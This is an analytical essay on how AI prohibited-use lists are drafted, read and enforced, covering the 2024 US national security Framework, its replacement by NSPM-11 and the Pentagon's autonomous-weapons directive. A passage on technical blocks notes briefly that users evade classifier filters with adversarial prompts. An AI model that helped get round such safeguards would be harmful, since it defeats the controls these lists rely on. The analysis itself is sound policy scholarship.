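# How prohibited-use lists for AI are written, interpreted and enforced

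## How a prohibited-use list is built

A prohibited-use list is a published set of purposes or practices for which people may not use an AI system. Governments write such lists for their own agencies and for the public, and companies write them for their customers. The US government issued one for its national security agencies in October 2024 and replaced it with a presidential memorandum in June 2026. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices across the EU, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attach usage policies to their models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers.

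How much an item on these lists forbids in practice depends on a few small words, who interprets them, and whether anyone can find out that a user has broken the rule, though most items look clear at first reading.

### The parts of a clause

An invented clause might read, "Police may not use AI for systematic tracking of people at protests in order to record their political views, except under a warrant." The clause has six parts, and changing any one of them changes which uses it bans.

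| Part | Words in the clause | Change them to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party bound | Police | Anyone | An employer or a university security office that does the same thing is now in |
| Act | use | sell or use | The company that supplies the tool is in, before any officer has switched it on |
| Object | people at protests | named people at protests | A system that follows anonymous figures through a crowd is out |
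| Purpose or effect | in order to record their political views | with the effect of revealing their political views | A crowd-safety camera is in, if its stored footage shows who attended which rally |
| Threshold | systematic | (delete the word) | One officer checking one photograph is in |
| Exception | except under a warrant | except under a warrant or in an emergency | Tracking without a judge is out of the ban whenever the police can show an emergency |

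A use falls under a ban only if it meets every condition and no exception covers it, so each condition a drafter adds narrows the ban. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), divides the European ban on harvesting facial images into four conditions: somebody markets, supplies or uses an AI system; the aim is to create or expand a facial recognition database; the tool gathers its material by untargeted scraping; and the images come from the internet or from surveillance cameras. A tool that collects pictures of one particular suspect does not meet the third condition, so the ban does not cover it.

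Lawyers call a word or phrase that narrows a prohibition a qualifier. "Solely" is a strong qualifier. If the invented clause read "solely in order to record their political views", it would not apply to a police force that also wanted the footage for managing traffic. The word "AI" narrows the clause too, so no version in the table covers an officer who takes notes by hand.

The first two parts, the party and the act, usually go together because different parties perform different acts. The two main parties under the AI Act are providers and deployers, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If a company sells tracking software to a city's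 police, the company is the provider and the police force is the deployer. A force that builds its own software is both. If a ban covers only use, the company can still sell the software.

### Why some cases stay unclear

Careful drafting cannot remove every doubtful case. The standard explanation comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. New inventions keep adding to the penumbra. Hart wrote that "someone must take the responsibility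 of deciding" such cases, because the doubt is about whether the word applies, which deduction cannot settle.

The protest clause also has borderline cases. A drone that counts heads may or may not be "tracking people". A candlelit vigil, or a football crowd that begins to chant against the government, may or may not be a protest.

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, doubted that the ordinary meaning of a rule's words could settle even its core cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another settles down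 for the night with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. The law was aimed at what the second man was doing, though only the first man slept. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without asking what it is for, and that a car seems an easy case only because any plausible purpose of the rule would exclude it.

Frederick Schauer argues in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that the dispute was about how much weight to give language and purpose, and beneath that about how formal a legal system ought to be, on which systems may reasonably differ. He also recalls that Hart was originally criticizing scholars who had studied hard appeal cases for so long that they thought law far less certain than it is from day to day. The same mistake is possible with AI, because the disputes that reach the newspapers are a skewed sample and most requests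 to a chatbot are nowhere near a prohibition.

Reading a rule by its wording and reading it by its purpose can give different answers. If the invented clause were shortened to "Police may not use AI to track people at protests", officers who used AI to follow a missing child from camera to camera through a march would break the wording, though hardly the purpose. Officers who used it to track every passenger on the morning trains into the city would comply with the wording but defeat the purpose. Fuller seems right that wording alone will sometimes give silly answers. But reading by purpose works best when a rule has one purpose, or several that support the same reading. A protest clause might exist to protect privacy, free assembly or the reputation of the police, and where those aims support different readings, a dispute over what a word means becomes a dispute over what the clause is for.

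A reader needs to know who decides doubtful cases and how broadly they read the rules. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, but they say authorities should read the bans narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. Klyman found that under a company's policy, the developer alone decides what is acceptable and rarely explains how it enforces the rules.

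The first reader of a rule is increasingly an AI model. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked each model whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equal treatment and one on acting solely for humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%. Many of the rules were much looser than a normal prohibition (one required the model to "demonstrate caution"), and a single dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, so a tightly written ban should produce less of it. Rewriting the rules reduced the disagreement. Telling the models which method of interpretation to follow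 generally did too, though for some rules only a few methods helped. Without such an instruction, the models mostly leaned towards broad readings, whereas the Commission asks European authorities for narrow ones.

### Rules and standards

Drafters can write a prohibition as a rule or a standard. In legal theory, a rule's content is fixed in advance, while a standard's is decided case by case, after people have acted. For example, "Police may not run face recognition on footage of any gathering of more than 50 people" is a rule, and "Police may not use AI in ways that unreasonably discourage lawful protest" is a standard. Real lists contain both. An especially clear rule comes from the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, which in 2024 forbade customers to automatically post its models' text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it.

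In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argues that rules typically take more work to create than standards, because someone has to decide their content before anyone acts. Standards take more work to follow and enforce, since each person must predict what a judge will decide, and the judge must then decide it. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. Because a rule is drafted once but a standard must be interpreted each time it is applied, this favours rules for conduct that recurs thousands of times a day, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied.

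The drawback of a rule is that it can leave out cases it should cover and include cases it shouldn't. The 50-person rule doesn't apply to a vigil of 40 people, but it does apply to a football match. It also leaves out software that recognises people by their walk, which the standard would cover without amendment. A standard also has a political advantage because, as He and colleagues note, drafters who disagree can all vote for an ambiguous text, each with a preferred meaning in mind. Commercial contracts are full of vague terms as well, and how a court interprets one depends heavily on which side has to prove what.

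### Purposes, outputs and prior approval

Prohibitions also differ in what they restrict. A ban on a purpose forbids using a system for some end, such as recording political views. A ban on a capability or an output applies whatever the user's purpose, as in a rule that no system may match faces in a crowd to names or that no model may write malware. A duty to obtain approval requires someone's permission before a use but does not ban it outright. The invented clause combines a ban on a purpose with a duty to obtain approval, in this case a warrant from a judge.

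Klyman found that company policies forbid both content, such as harassment or disinformation, and types of activity, as when Google barred "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". The difference matters most for enforcement. A reviewer can often recognise forbidden content by looking at it, but a list of names and addresses looks the same whether a charity or a stalker asked for it.

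The difficulty is greatest with dual-use material, meaning knowledge or tools that have both legitimate and harmful uses. A question about the surface proteins of a virus could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Banning the answer would also block the researcher, while a rule against harmful purposes relies on the attacker to be honest. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) attributes the problem to a lack of trustworthy information about who is asking and why. It proposes a form of prior approval in which the system checks whether an answer belongs to a high-risk category and, if it does, releases it only to users with a verified credential, such as a biosafety certificate. An attacker who might have succeeded with a clever prompt would then need real credentials. This is an improvement, but the certificate only establishes who the user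 is, so the system must still infer why they are asking.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a way to base access to dual-use capabilities on why applicants want them. The developer first decides which uses warrant access, and may then ask applicants to state their intended use, much as many universities require scientists to submit protocols for dual-use research. The developer also checks applicants' identity and trustworthiness, including by searching lists of known or suspected terrorists. Applicants can still lie about their intended use, but the developer will have a record of the false statement under their name.

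### Four legal forms

The same sentence has different force depending on the document that contains it.

A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and only the legislature can change it. An executive order or departmental directive binds officials under the command of whoever issued it. It is quicker to write than a statute, but a successor can cancel it in a day. It also usually gives outsiders no right to sue.

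Companies make their usage policies binding by including them in the terms of service that customers accept. A large customer may negotiate different, unpublished terms. Contract and statute can both prohibit the same use. The European Commission expects providers to prohibit the practices banned by the AI Act in their terms of use, but a deployer that breaks the ban is liable even if the provider's terms don't mention it.

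A licence is permission to use something on conditions. It is the usual form for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. It also has the weakest legal basis of the four. Klyman explains that these are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. Some lawyers add that the developer cannot sue a person who received the model from somebody else. Companies with cautious legal departments will probably comply anyway. Open-weight developers in Klyman's sample nonetheless listed an average of 24.5 prohibited uses, against 20 for closed developers. Part of the difference comes from standard licence texts. Klyman also suggests that there is little downside to adding a ban that the developer cannot enforce against individual users.

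### Four means of enforcement

A regulator acts from outside and mostly after the event, on its own initiative or on a complaint. To apply a ban like the protest clause, it has to establish who ran the system, in what setting and for what purpose. It has legal powers to investigate, but somebody must first notice a possible violation, and people whom the police track in secret are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

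In internal review, lawyers or a senior official at the organisation that wants to use the system examine a plan before it goes ahead. These reviewers can know more about the user than anyone else because they can ask the user directly. But they work for the same employer, so they depend on candour from colleagues who want the plan approved.

A supplier whose contract allows it can limit a customer's access, close the account or end the agreement, but it needs evidence of a breach. Getting that evidence usually means monitoring what customers do, which reduces their privacy. Even then, the supplier may be unable to tell whether a use is prohibited. The European Commission gives the example of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions, a function the AI Act bans at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. The provider may have no way of knowing whether the person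 on camera is an employee or a patient. The Commission expects the provider to act once it learns of misuse, but does not want providers to monitor everything their customers do.

A technical block works at the moment of use. It usually relies on a classifier, a model that scores requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a human reviewer. A basic classifier uses no information about the user, which makes it easy to run on every request. But because it has only the text to go on, it suits bans on outputs much better than bans on purposes. Users also find ways around these filters with adversarial prompts. When an open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, the developer usually cannot monitor requests, and it has no account to close.

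## The 2024 US national security framework and the memorandum that replaced it

The Biden administration's list for national security agencies relied almost entirely on internal review. It appeared on 24 October 2024 in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, a companion to the presidential memorandum NSM-25, and barred the agencies from using AI for nine purposes. President Trump rescinded both documents on 5 June 2026.

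The Framework applied only to AI that formed part of a national security system. The law firm Covington summarises these as systems for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, along with systems that are themselves classified. All other federal AI came under civilian rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which in 2024 contained no outright prohibitions. The same immigration software could therefore be prohibited as part of one system but not another. In expert reactions collected by Just Security that October, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center complained that the public did not know which set of rules applied to which programmes.

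### The nine prohibitions

All nine prohibitions followed the phrase "with the intent or purpose to", so a harmful effect was not enough. If an agency buys software to find smugglers and later learns that it flags far more Muslims than other travellers, the agency has not used AI for the purpose of disadvantaging Muslims, though that defence becomes harder to believe if the agency keeps using the software. The phrase fits some of the nine awkwardly. One covered circulating a report without a sufficient warning, which hardly anyone sets out to do, and an analyst who forgets the warning has no such purpose.

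| The Framework banned AI use intended to | Qualifier | Relation to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising rights such as free speech and assembly | "based solely on" | Adds a little, because it covers tracking without any punishment |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Restates it |
| Disadvantage people for their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | "unlawfully" | Restates it |
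| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Adds a duty to have a justification |
| Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data | "relying solely on" | Adds a ban |
| Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | "without" rigorous testing and trained oversight | Adds specific conditions to the general duties of the law of war |
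| Decide a person's immigration classification or admission to the country | "final determination" | Adds an explicit bar on AI to laws that already give the decision to officials |
| Produce and circulate intelligence reports | "based solely on AI outputs" and "without sufficient warnings" | Adds a duty to label |
| Remove the human "in the loop" from presidential decisions on nuclear weapons | "critical to informing and executing" | Repeats a policy the US had already declared, on a point where the law said little |

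The two "unlawfully" clauses banned nothing that was legal before, and the Framework had already directed agencies, in the sentence just ahead of the list, to refrain from any use of AI that breaks domestic or international law. The clauses may still have helped agency programmers with no legal training know which kinds of illegality to look for.

The first clause offered more because it banned tracking people for their speech, and the Constitution protects people much less against being watched for protected speech than against being punished for it. But the ban applied only to tracking based "solely" on speech, which removed most of the added protection. Patel noted in Just Security that agencies can typically point to some other reason for targeting someone. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union agreed, and said the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got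 round similar restrictions by naming an additional basis, "however vague or unfounded". An agency that wants to follow the organisers of a march may only need to find that one of them was once arrested or recently travelled abroad.

Some qualifier was probably necessary, because investigators often have to treat speech as evidence, for instance when a man who has bought explosives also writes online about whom he hates. A ban on giving any weight to protected speech would hinder them. "Primarily" would have allowed for that case and been harder to evade, but it would have led to arguments about how much weight each reason carried.

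"Solely" has an odder effect in the biometric clause. The clause prohibits software that guesses a person's religion from a photograph of the face alone, but not software that also uses the surname and neighbourhood, even though the extra information makes the guess more likely to be right and so more useful to anyone who wants to single out a religious group.

The nuclear clause had the fewest loopholes, but somebody still had to decide which steps were "critical to informing" the President. Under the text, a model that summarises incoming missile warnings for a duty officer could count as either critical or clerical.

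### The line between prohibited and high-impact

Below the prohibitions the Framework placed a tier of high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue with added safeguards. The general definition covered AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. A list of examples followed, and the Framework presumed a use to be high-impact if AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of them:

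- tracking or identifying people in real time, based solely on biometrics, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, where this could affect their liberty, job, immigration status or rights
- determining immigration status or admission
- handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon
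- running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight and could spread or damage critical infrastructure
- using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis
- the uses on OMB's civilian list, if they take place in the United States, affect US persons or bear on immigration

Before any such use, an agency had to write a risk and impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against overreliance on its output. A reviewer who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it, where practicable.

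Immigration decisions appear in both tiers because AI could not make the final determination but could significantly influence it. For example, an agency might use software that reads asylum claims and recommends granting or refusing each one. The agency would break the prohibition if the software sent out the refusals itself. If an official read every file, consulted the recommendation and departed from it in one case out of eight, the use would be high-impact and the safeguards would apply.

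Now suppose the official has 200 files to clear in an eight-hour day, less than two and a half minutes each, and approves all 200 recommendations. The Framework's wording probably still allowed this. The official issued each decision, and the Framework didn't require a minimum amount of thought. The high-impact tier even covered AI that "controls" the outcome, which suggests that the drafters expected some systems to effectively decide cases. The agency could add that it intended the software to assist officials, not to make final determinations.

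The opposing argument is that the clause forbade AI to "adjudicate or otherwise render a final determination", and adjudicating normally means weighing a claim, which only the software does in this office. The clause's purpose also supports this reading, since there is little reason to require a human decision-maker who doesn't decide anything. This reading is better policy, but it would need a reviewer willing to check whether the person who signed actually made the decision. The case for it would be strongest if managers had set the quota knowing that nobody could read the files.

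An approval rate of 100% would not prove that an official was rubber-stamping recommendations, because a careful official using a very accurate system could also approve them all. A reviewer could learn more by planting some obviously wrong recommendations and counting how many the official catches. The Framework did not require such a test, but it did require agencies to counter "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight". These safeguards are the main protection against rubber-stamping, but agencies could waive them, though not the prohibition.

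The asylum seeker would probably never find out that AI had been used, because, as Toomey pointed out, the 2024 documents gave people no general right to be told or to contest the result. The main exception was for government employment. If AI informed a decision not to hire or promote someone, the agency had to tell that person, as far as the law allowed, and offer an appeal to a human where practicable.

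Although written as a prohibition, the casualty clause let a targeting team use AI to estimate how many civilians were in a building if the system had been through "rigorous testing and assurance" and trained staff oversaw the estimate with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The agency doing the targeting would decide what these standards required. The doubt about the official with 200 files also applies to an analyst with four minutes to check an estimate. However, the clause was firmer than the high-impact safeguards in one respect, because its conditions were part of the prohibition and no official could waive them.

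The Framework let agencies circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output if they warned readers of this, and it presumed that finished analysis of this kind was high-impact. An analyst who rewrote one paragraph of a report could argue that it no longer rested "solely" on AI. On that reading, the agency would not have to warn readers that AI had produced the rest, and the use would no longer be presumed high-impact, although it might still meet the general definition.

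### Who enforced the list

Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and set up an AI governance board, normally chaired by that officer. The officer's duty to oversee compliance, including with the list of prohibited uses, was in tension with the duty to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use.

Department heads could add prohibitions and had to publish them, but could put sensitive entries in a classified annex. Agencies also had to compile a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses for the President's national security adviser. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, reported that these inventories had no public reporting requirement, unlike those of civilian agencies. The inventories covered only high-impact uses, and agencies had no regular occasion to certify that they were complying with the nine prohibitions, so a breach would be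 discovered mainly if somebody reported it.

The Framework required agencies to give operators a protected way to report prohibited uses internally and to update their whistleblower protections as appropriate. Agencies were only asked to consider making their oversight officials responsible for reporting misuse to the leadership and for ensuring that the agency could handle complaints, including anonymous ones. The Framework required "appropriate mechanisms" of accountability but named no penalty, so each agency had to decide what happened to an offender.

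Chief AI Officers could waive any of the minimum safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. They could not delegate this power. For each waiver, they had to determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. They had to report the waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

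None of this applied to the nine prohibitions, which had no waiver procedure. An agency that wanted to do something on the list had to fit it within a qualifier in the prohibition's wording or persuade the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials from across the government, to amend the list.

A footnote stated that the Framework created no right enforceable against the United States, its agencies or its officials. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, observed in Just Security that agencies did not have to report to Congress, and suggested that the National Security Council should lead a joint review of high-impact operations. Brianna Rosen, a former member of the council's staff, objected to intelligence agencies both running the waiver process and "grading [their] own homework". Patel doubted that the internal watchdogs would be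 effective even with good procedures, saying that similar offices at the Department of Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop religious profiling and the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs.

There is very little evidence of how the Framework worked in practice. Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to start applying the safeguards, and by then the administration had changed. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that, in his first week back in office, Trump told officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. The Framework formally stayed in force for another 16 months, but no department appears to have published a waiver count or a list of added prohibitions. The missing counts matter more than the missing lists because the Framework required departments to publish the counts. Their absence suggests that departments were ignoring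 at least part of the Framework well before Trump cancelled it, though agencies may have kept applying other parts out of public view.

### One sentence in place of nine

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) revoked the list. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", and the Framework was the main piece of that guidance. The closest the new memorandum comes to a list is a sentence in section 2(d) that bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor speech, to build in ideological bias, or for surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful".

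The sentence is broader than the list it replaced in a few respects. It covers developing AI as well as using it. The ban on censorship is not limited by the word "unlawfully", so on its face it could cover lawful suppression of speech. "Unauthorized" may also cover conduct that "unlawful" does not, such as an employee breaking an agency's internal rules to look up a former partner. The ban on ideological bias is new, and it is very hard to apply because the memorandum does not define the term. The memorandum also leaves censorship and surveillance undefined, though it defines eleven other terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command".

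NSPM-11's surveillance ban adds little for anyone who wants to know what an agency may do. If an agency used AI to track people solely because they went to a peaceful rally, the Framework prohibited it, whatever surveillance law allowed. Under NSPM-11, someone must first decide whether the tracking is unauthorised or unlawful. But if the agency also has a tip that one marcher plans to break windows, the Framework's ban would not apply, and whether the tracking is allowed depends on surveillance law under both documents. The word "solely" made the Framework's ban so narrow that its loss matters mainly when an agency has no other reason for the tracking, which few agencies would admit.

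Section 2(d) has no counterpart to the 2024 framework's specific AI rules on emotional states, biometric inference, casualty estimates, immigration decisions, warning labels or nuclear weapons, which bound every national security agency. Using software to issue final refusals of asylum, for example, is neither censorship nor surveillance, so section 2(d) does not cover it. Whether an agency may do so now depends on immigration law and the agency's own rules. Other laws and policies, including the law of war, still apply in all these areas, and NSPM-11 separately orders the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

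Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave the OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for those systems, 90 days to issue a policy on AI governance. Section 3(d) set the same deadline for a classified annex. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and three months later there is no public sign of either document.

Officials may have met the deadline without publishing the governance policy. A classified annex would not appear in public, and the administration has withheld at least one other AI policy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had finalised a voluntary testing scheme in August without releasing it. Even if the governance policy exists, people outside the government still cannot find out which uses it forbids.

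Under the memorandum, the new policy should match the civilian rules as closely as is appropriate, in particular a 2025 OMB memorandum that requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks. A policy on that model would bring back something like the Framework's second tier, but not necessarily a list of prohibitions.

### Whether the change matters

The administration's main argument, made in NSPM-11, is that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while rivals pressed ahead with little regard for civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Neither document names a project that the nine prohibitions had blocked. The complaint is more plausible about the high-impact tier, whose assessments, tests, evaluations and inventories could easily take up months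 of staff time. The prohibitions cannot have slowed agencies very much if they were as easy to get round as the critics Patel and Toomey said.

A better argument for flexibility is that a short principle doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in 2024 that nobody could yet foresee all the advantages and drawbacks of the technology, so officials should keep reviewing the list to avoid ruling out useful applications. But the Framework was easy to amend, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, had praised, so the administration could have removed the clauses it disliked.

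The administration could also argue that existing law already protects people, and that commanders and agency heads should be accountable for obeying it. Section 2(d) of NSPM-11 makes them responsible "at every level of command". Nguyen and Horowitz are fairly warm toward this idea in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum and says experts from both parties have long wanted a clear human chain of accountability. Jack Shanahan, the founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, made much the same point in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, citing the emphasis on testing and control.

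They have a point about testing. The Framework required its tests only for high-impact and personnel uses, whereas NSPM-11 calls for AI testing across all the national security agencies, though in much less detail. The claim of continuity doesn't hold for the prohibitions, most of which have no successor. Horowitz also doubts whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and the memorandum depends heavily on that trust. Like the Framework, the memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it.

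The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects that agencies now have almost no guidance on how to respect the rights the memorandum invokes. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the country. The surveillance ban itself contains no such limit, but the fact sheet paraphrases it as a ban on unlawful surveillance "against the American people", which adds a limit and drops the word "unauthorized". If agencies adopt the fact sheet's reading, noncitizens may have good reason to worry.

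Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful surveillance. For now, the executive branch mostly does. Courts can rule only if a case reaches them, which is unlikely when the surveillance is secret. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban into statute.

That would do more than restoring the original list would. The Framework also left its interpretation to the agencies it bound, and it lasted only until a president decided to end it. But a junior analyst told to circulate an AI-written report without a label, or to let software make the final decision on a visa, could cite a specific line that the Chief AI Officer had no power to waive. Under NSPM-11, the same analyst has to argue about what the law allows, usually with the agency's own lawyers.

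## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 cancelled the 2024 Framework, but for autonomous weapons it only ordered the Pentagon to update its own policy, DoD Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the Directive in 2012 and last rewrote it in 2023. People often describe it as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, and official statements can give the same impression. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a summer 2026 news report, a Pentagon official says that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

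The Directive does not prohibit any class of weapon outright. It sets a standard for weapon design and requires senior officials to approve some weapons before the military develops them and again before troops receive them. A weapon that hunted enemy soldiers without human supervision would need both approvals, which officials might well refuse but have the power to grant.

Under the design standard, a weapon must allow the people in charge of it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the weapon only has to allow this judgment, it can meet the standard even if the officer who launches it barely thinks. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of the Directive, covers the officer's conduct in a separate rule, which requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care"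 and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

### Three classes of weapon

The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon monitored by someone who can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

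| Class | Who selects the target | Example | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The weapon | Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly find and strike targets without radio contact | Required, unless the weapon only does something like jamming equipment |
| Operator-supervised | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles as a sailor watches | Required, except for some defensive uses |
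| Semi-autonomous | An operator | The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 | Not required, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |

A semi-autonomous weapon can still do much on its own. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each quadcopter could correct its course after losing the radio signal, rank targets with its onboard camera and detonate by itself.

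The official's phrase "human in the loop" roughly describes the semi-autonomous class. It may describe the military's current practice, but the Directive does not require a human in the loop, since it also provides for weapons that select their own targets. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hasn't.

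### One weapon through the procedure

Suppose the Navy wants an uncrewed boat that patrols a strait for days at a time, recognises enemy missile boats by camera and radar, and fires on them without human approval.

The Navy would first check whether the Directive applies. The 2012 edition excluded cyber operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. The Directive covers an armed patrol boat but not a sea mine, although a mine also sinks ships that nobody has individually selected.

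The boat is an autonomous weapon because it picks its own targets. Giving a sailor on shore a video feed and a stop button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still be an autonomous weapon and need senior approval unless an exemption applied. Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the 2012 edition exempted two uses. The first was the use of operator-supervised weapons to defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle locally against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that the weapons did not select humans as targets. The second was non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. The 2023 edition kept both and added operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A gun that protected the patrol boat from incoming drones under a sailor's supervision would therefore need no senior approval, but hunting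 missile boats fits none of the exemptions.

Three officials must then approve the project before formal development begins. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list them as the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2012 edition told the officials who then held this job to satisfy themselves on five points:

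- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment.
- The weapon can finish an attack within the time its commander intended, and if it can't, it breaks off or asks for instructions.
- Safety features reduce the chance that it attacks the wrong thing or that an enemy takes control of it.
- The developers have a plan to test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
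- Lawyers have carried out a preliminary review.

Once the Navy has built and tested the boat, it needs a second approval before sending it to the fleet. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary in this review, and the other two officials decide again. The 2012 edition required a demonstration at this stage, rather than just plans, that the weapon, its controls and its crews' training allowed people to exercise appropriate judgment. It also required the lawyers to have finished their review.

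Later changes to the boat need more testing. If engineers update its software, they must check that the critical safety features still work and test any new way of operating that the update introduces. If a modification or new use of an approved weapon would itself need senior approval, commanders must get that approval first. These rules come from the 2012 edition, which predates software that a supplier retrains every few weeks.

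If war broke out and the Navy wanted the boats next month, any of the approving officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver on grounds of urgent military need. The Deputy Secretary decides what counts as urgent. In the 2012 edition, a waiver could remove everything in the senior review except the legal review. The general design standard, set out elsewhere in the document, formally still applied, but the three officials no longer had to check that the weapon met it.

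The 2012 edition names no penalty for breaking the rules. It directs the armed services to consider supporting only systems that conform to the Directive, so the main sanction is that a weapon without approval should not receive funding or reach the troops. This is internal review like that in the 2024 Framework, but the reviewers are much more senior and must act at two fixed points. A Chief AI Officer might never hear of a prohibited use, whereas it would be harder for the Navy to buy a fleet of autonomous boats without the under secretaries' knowledge.

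### Where the definitions strain

The procedure depends on the first classification, and some weapons are hard to classify. The Directive's examples of a specific target group include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spots it, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for the tanks one by one.

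The answer depends on what the operator selected. If the operator selected those twelve tanks, they remain selected wherever they go, and the swarm is semi-autonomous as long as it can tell them from other tanks. That might be possible if a drone had kept all twelve in view since the first sighting. But if the swarm looks for anything resembling a tank within five kilometres, its software determines which vehicles belonged to the formation, so the weapon is selecting the targets. It could easily pick a tank that arrived later from another unit. Limiting the search area makes such mistakes rarer, but the weapon still selects the targets within it.

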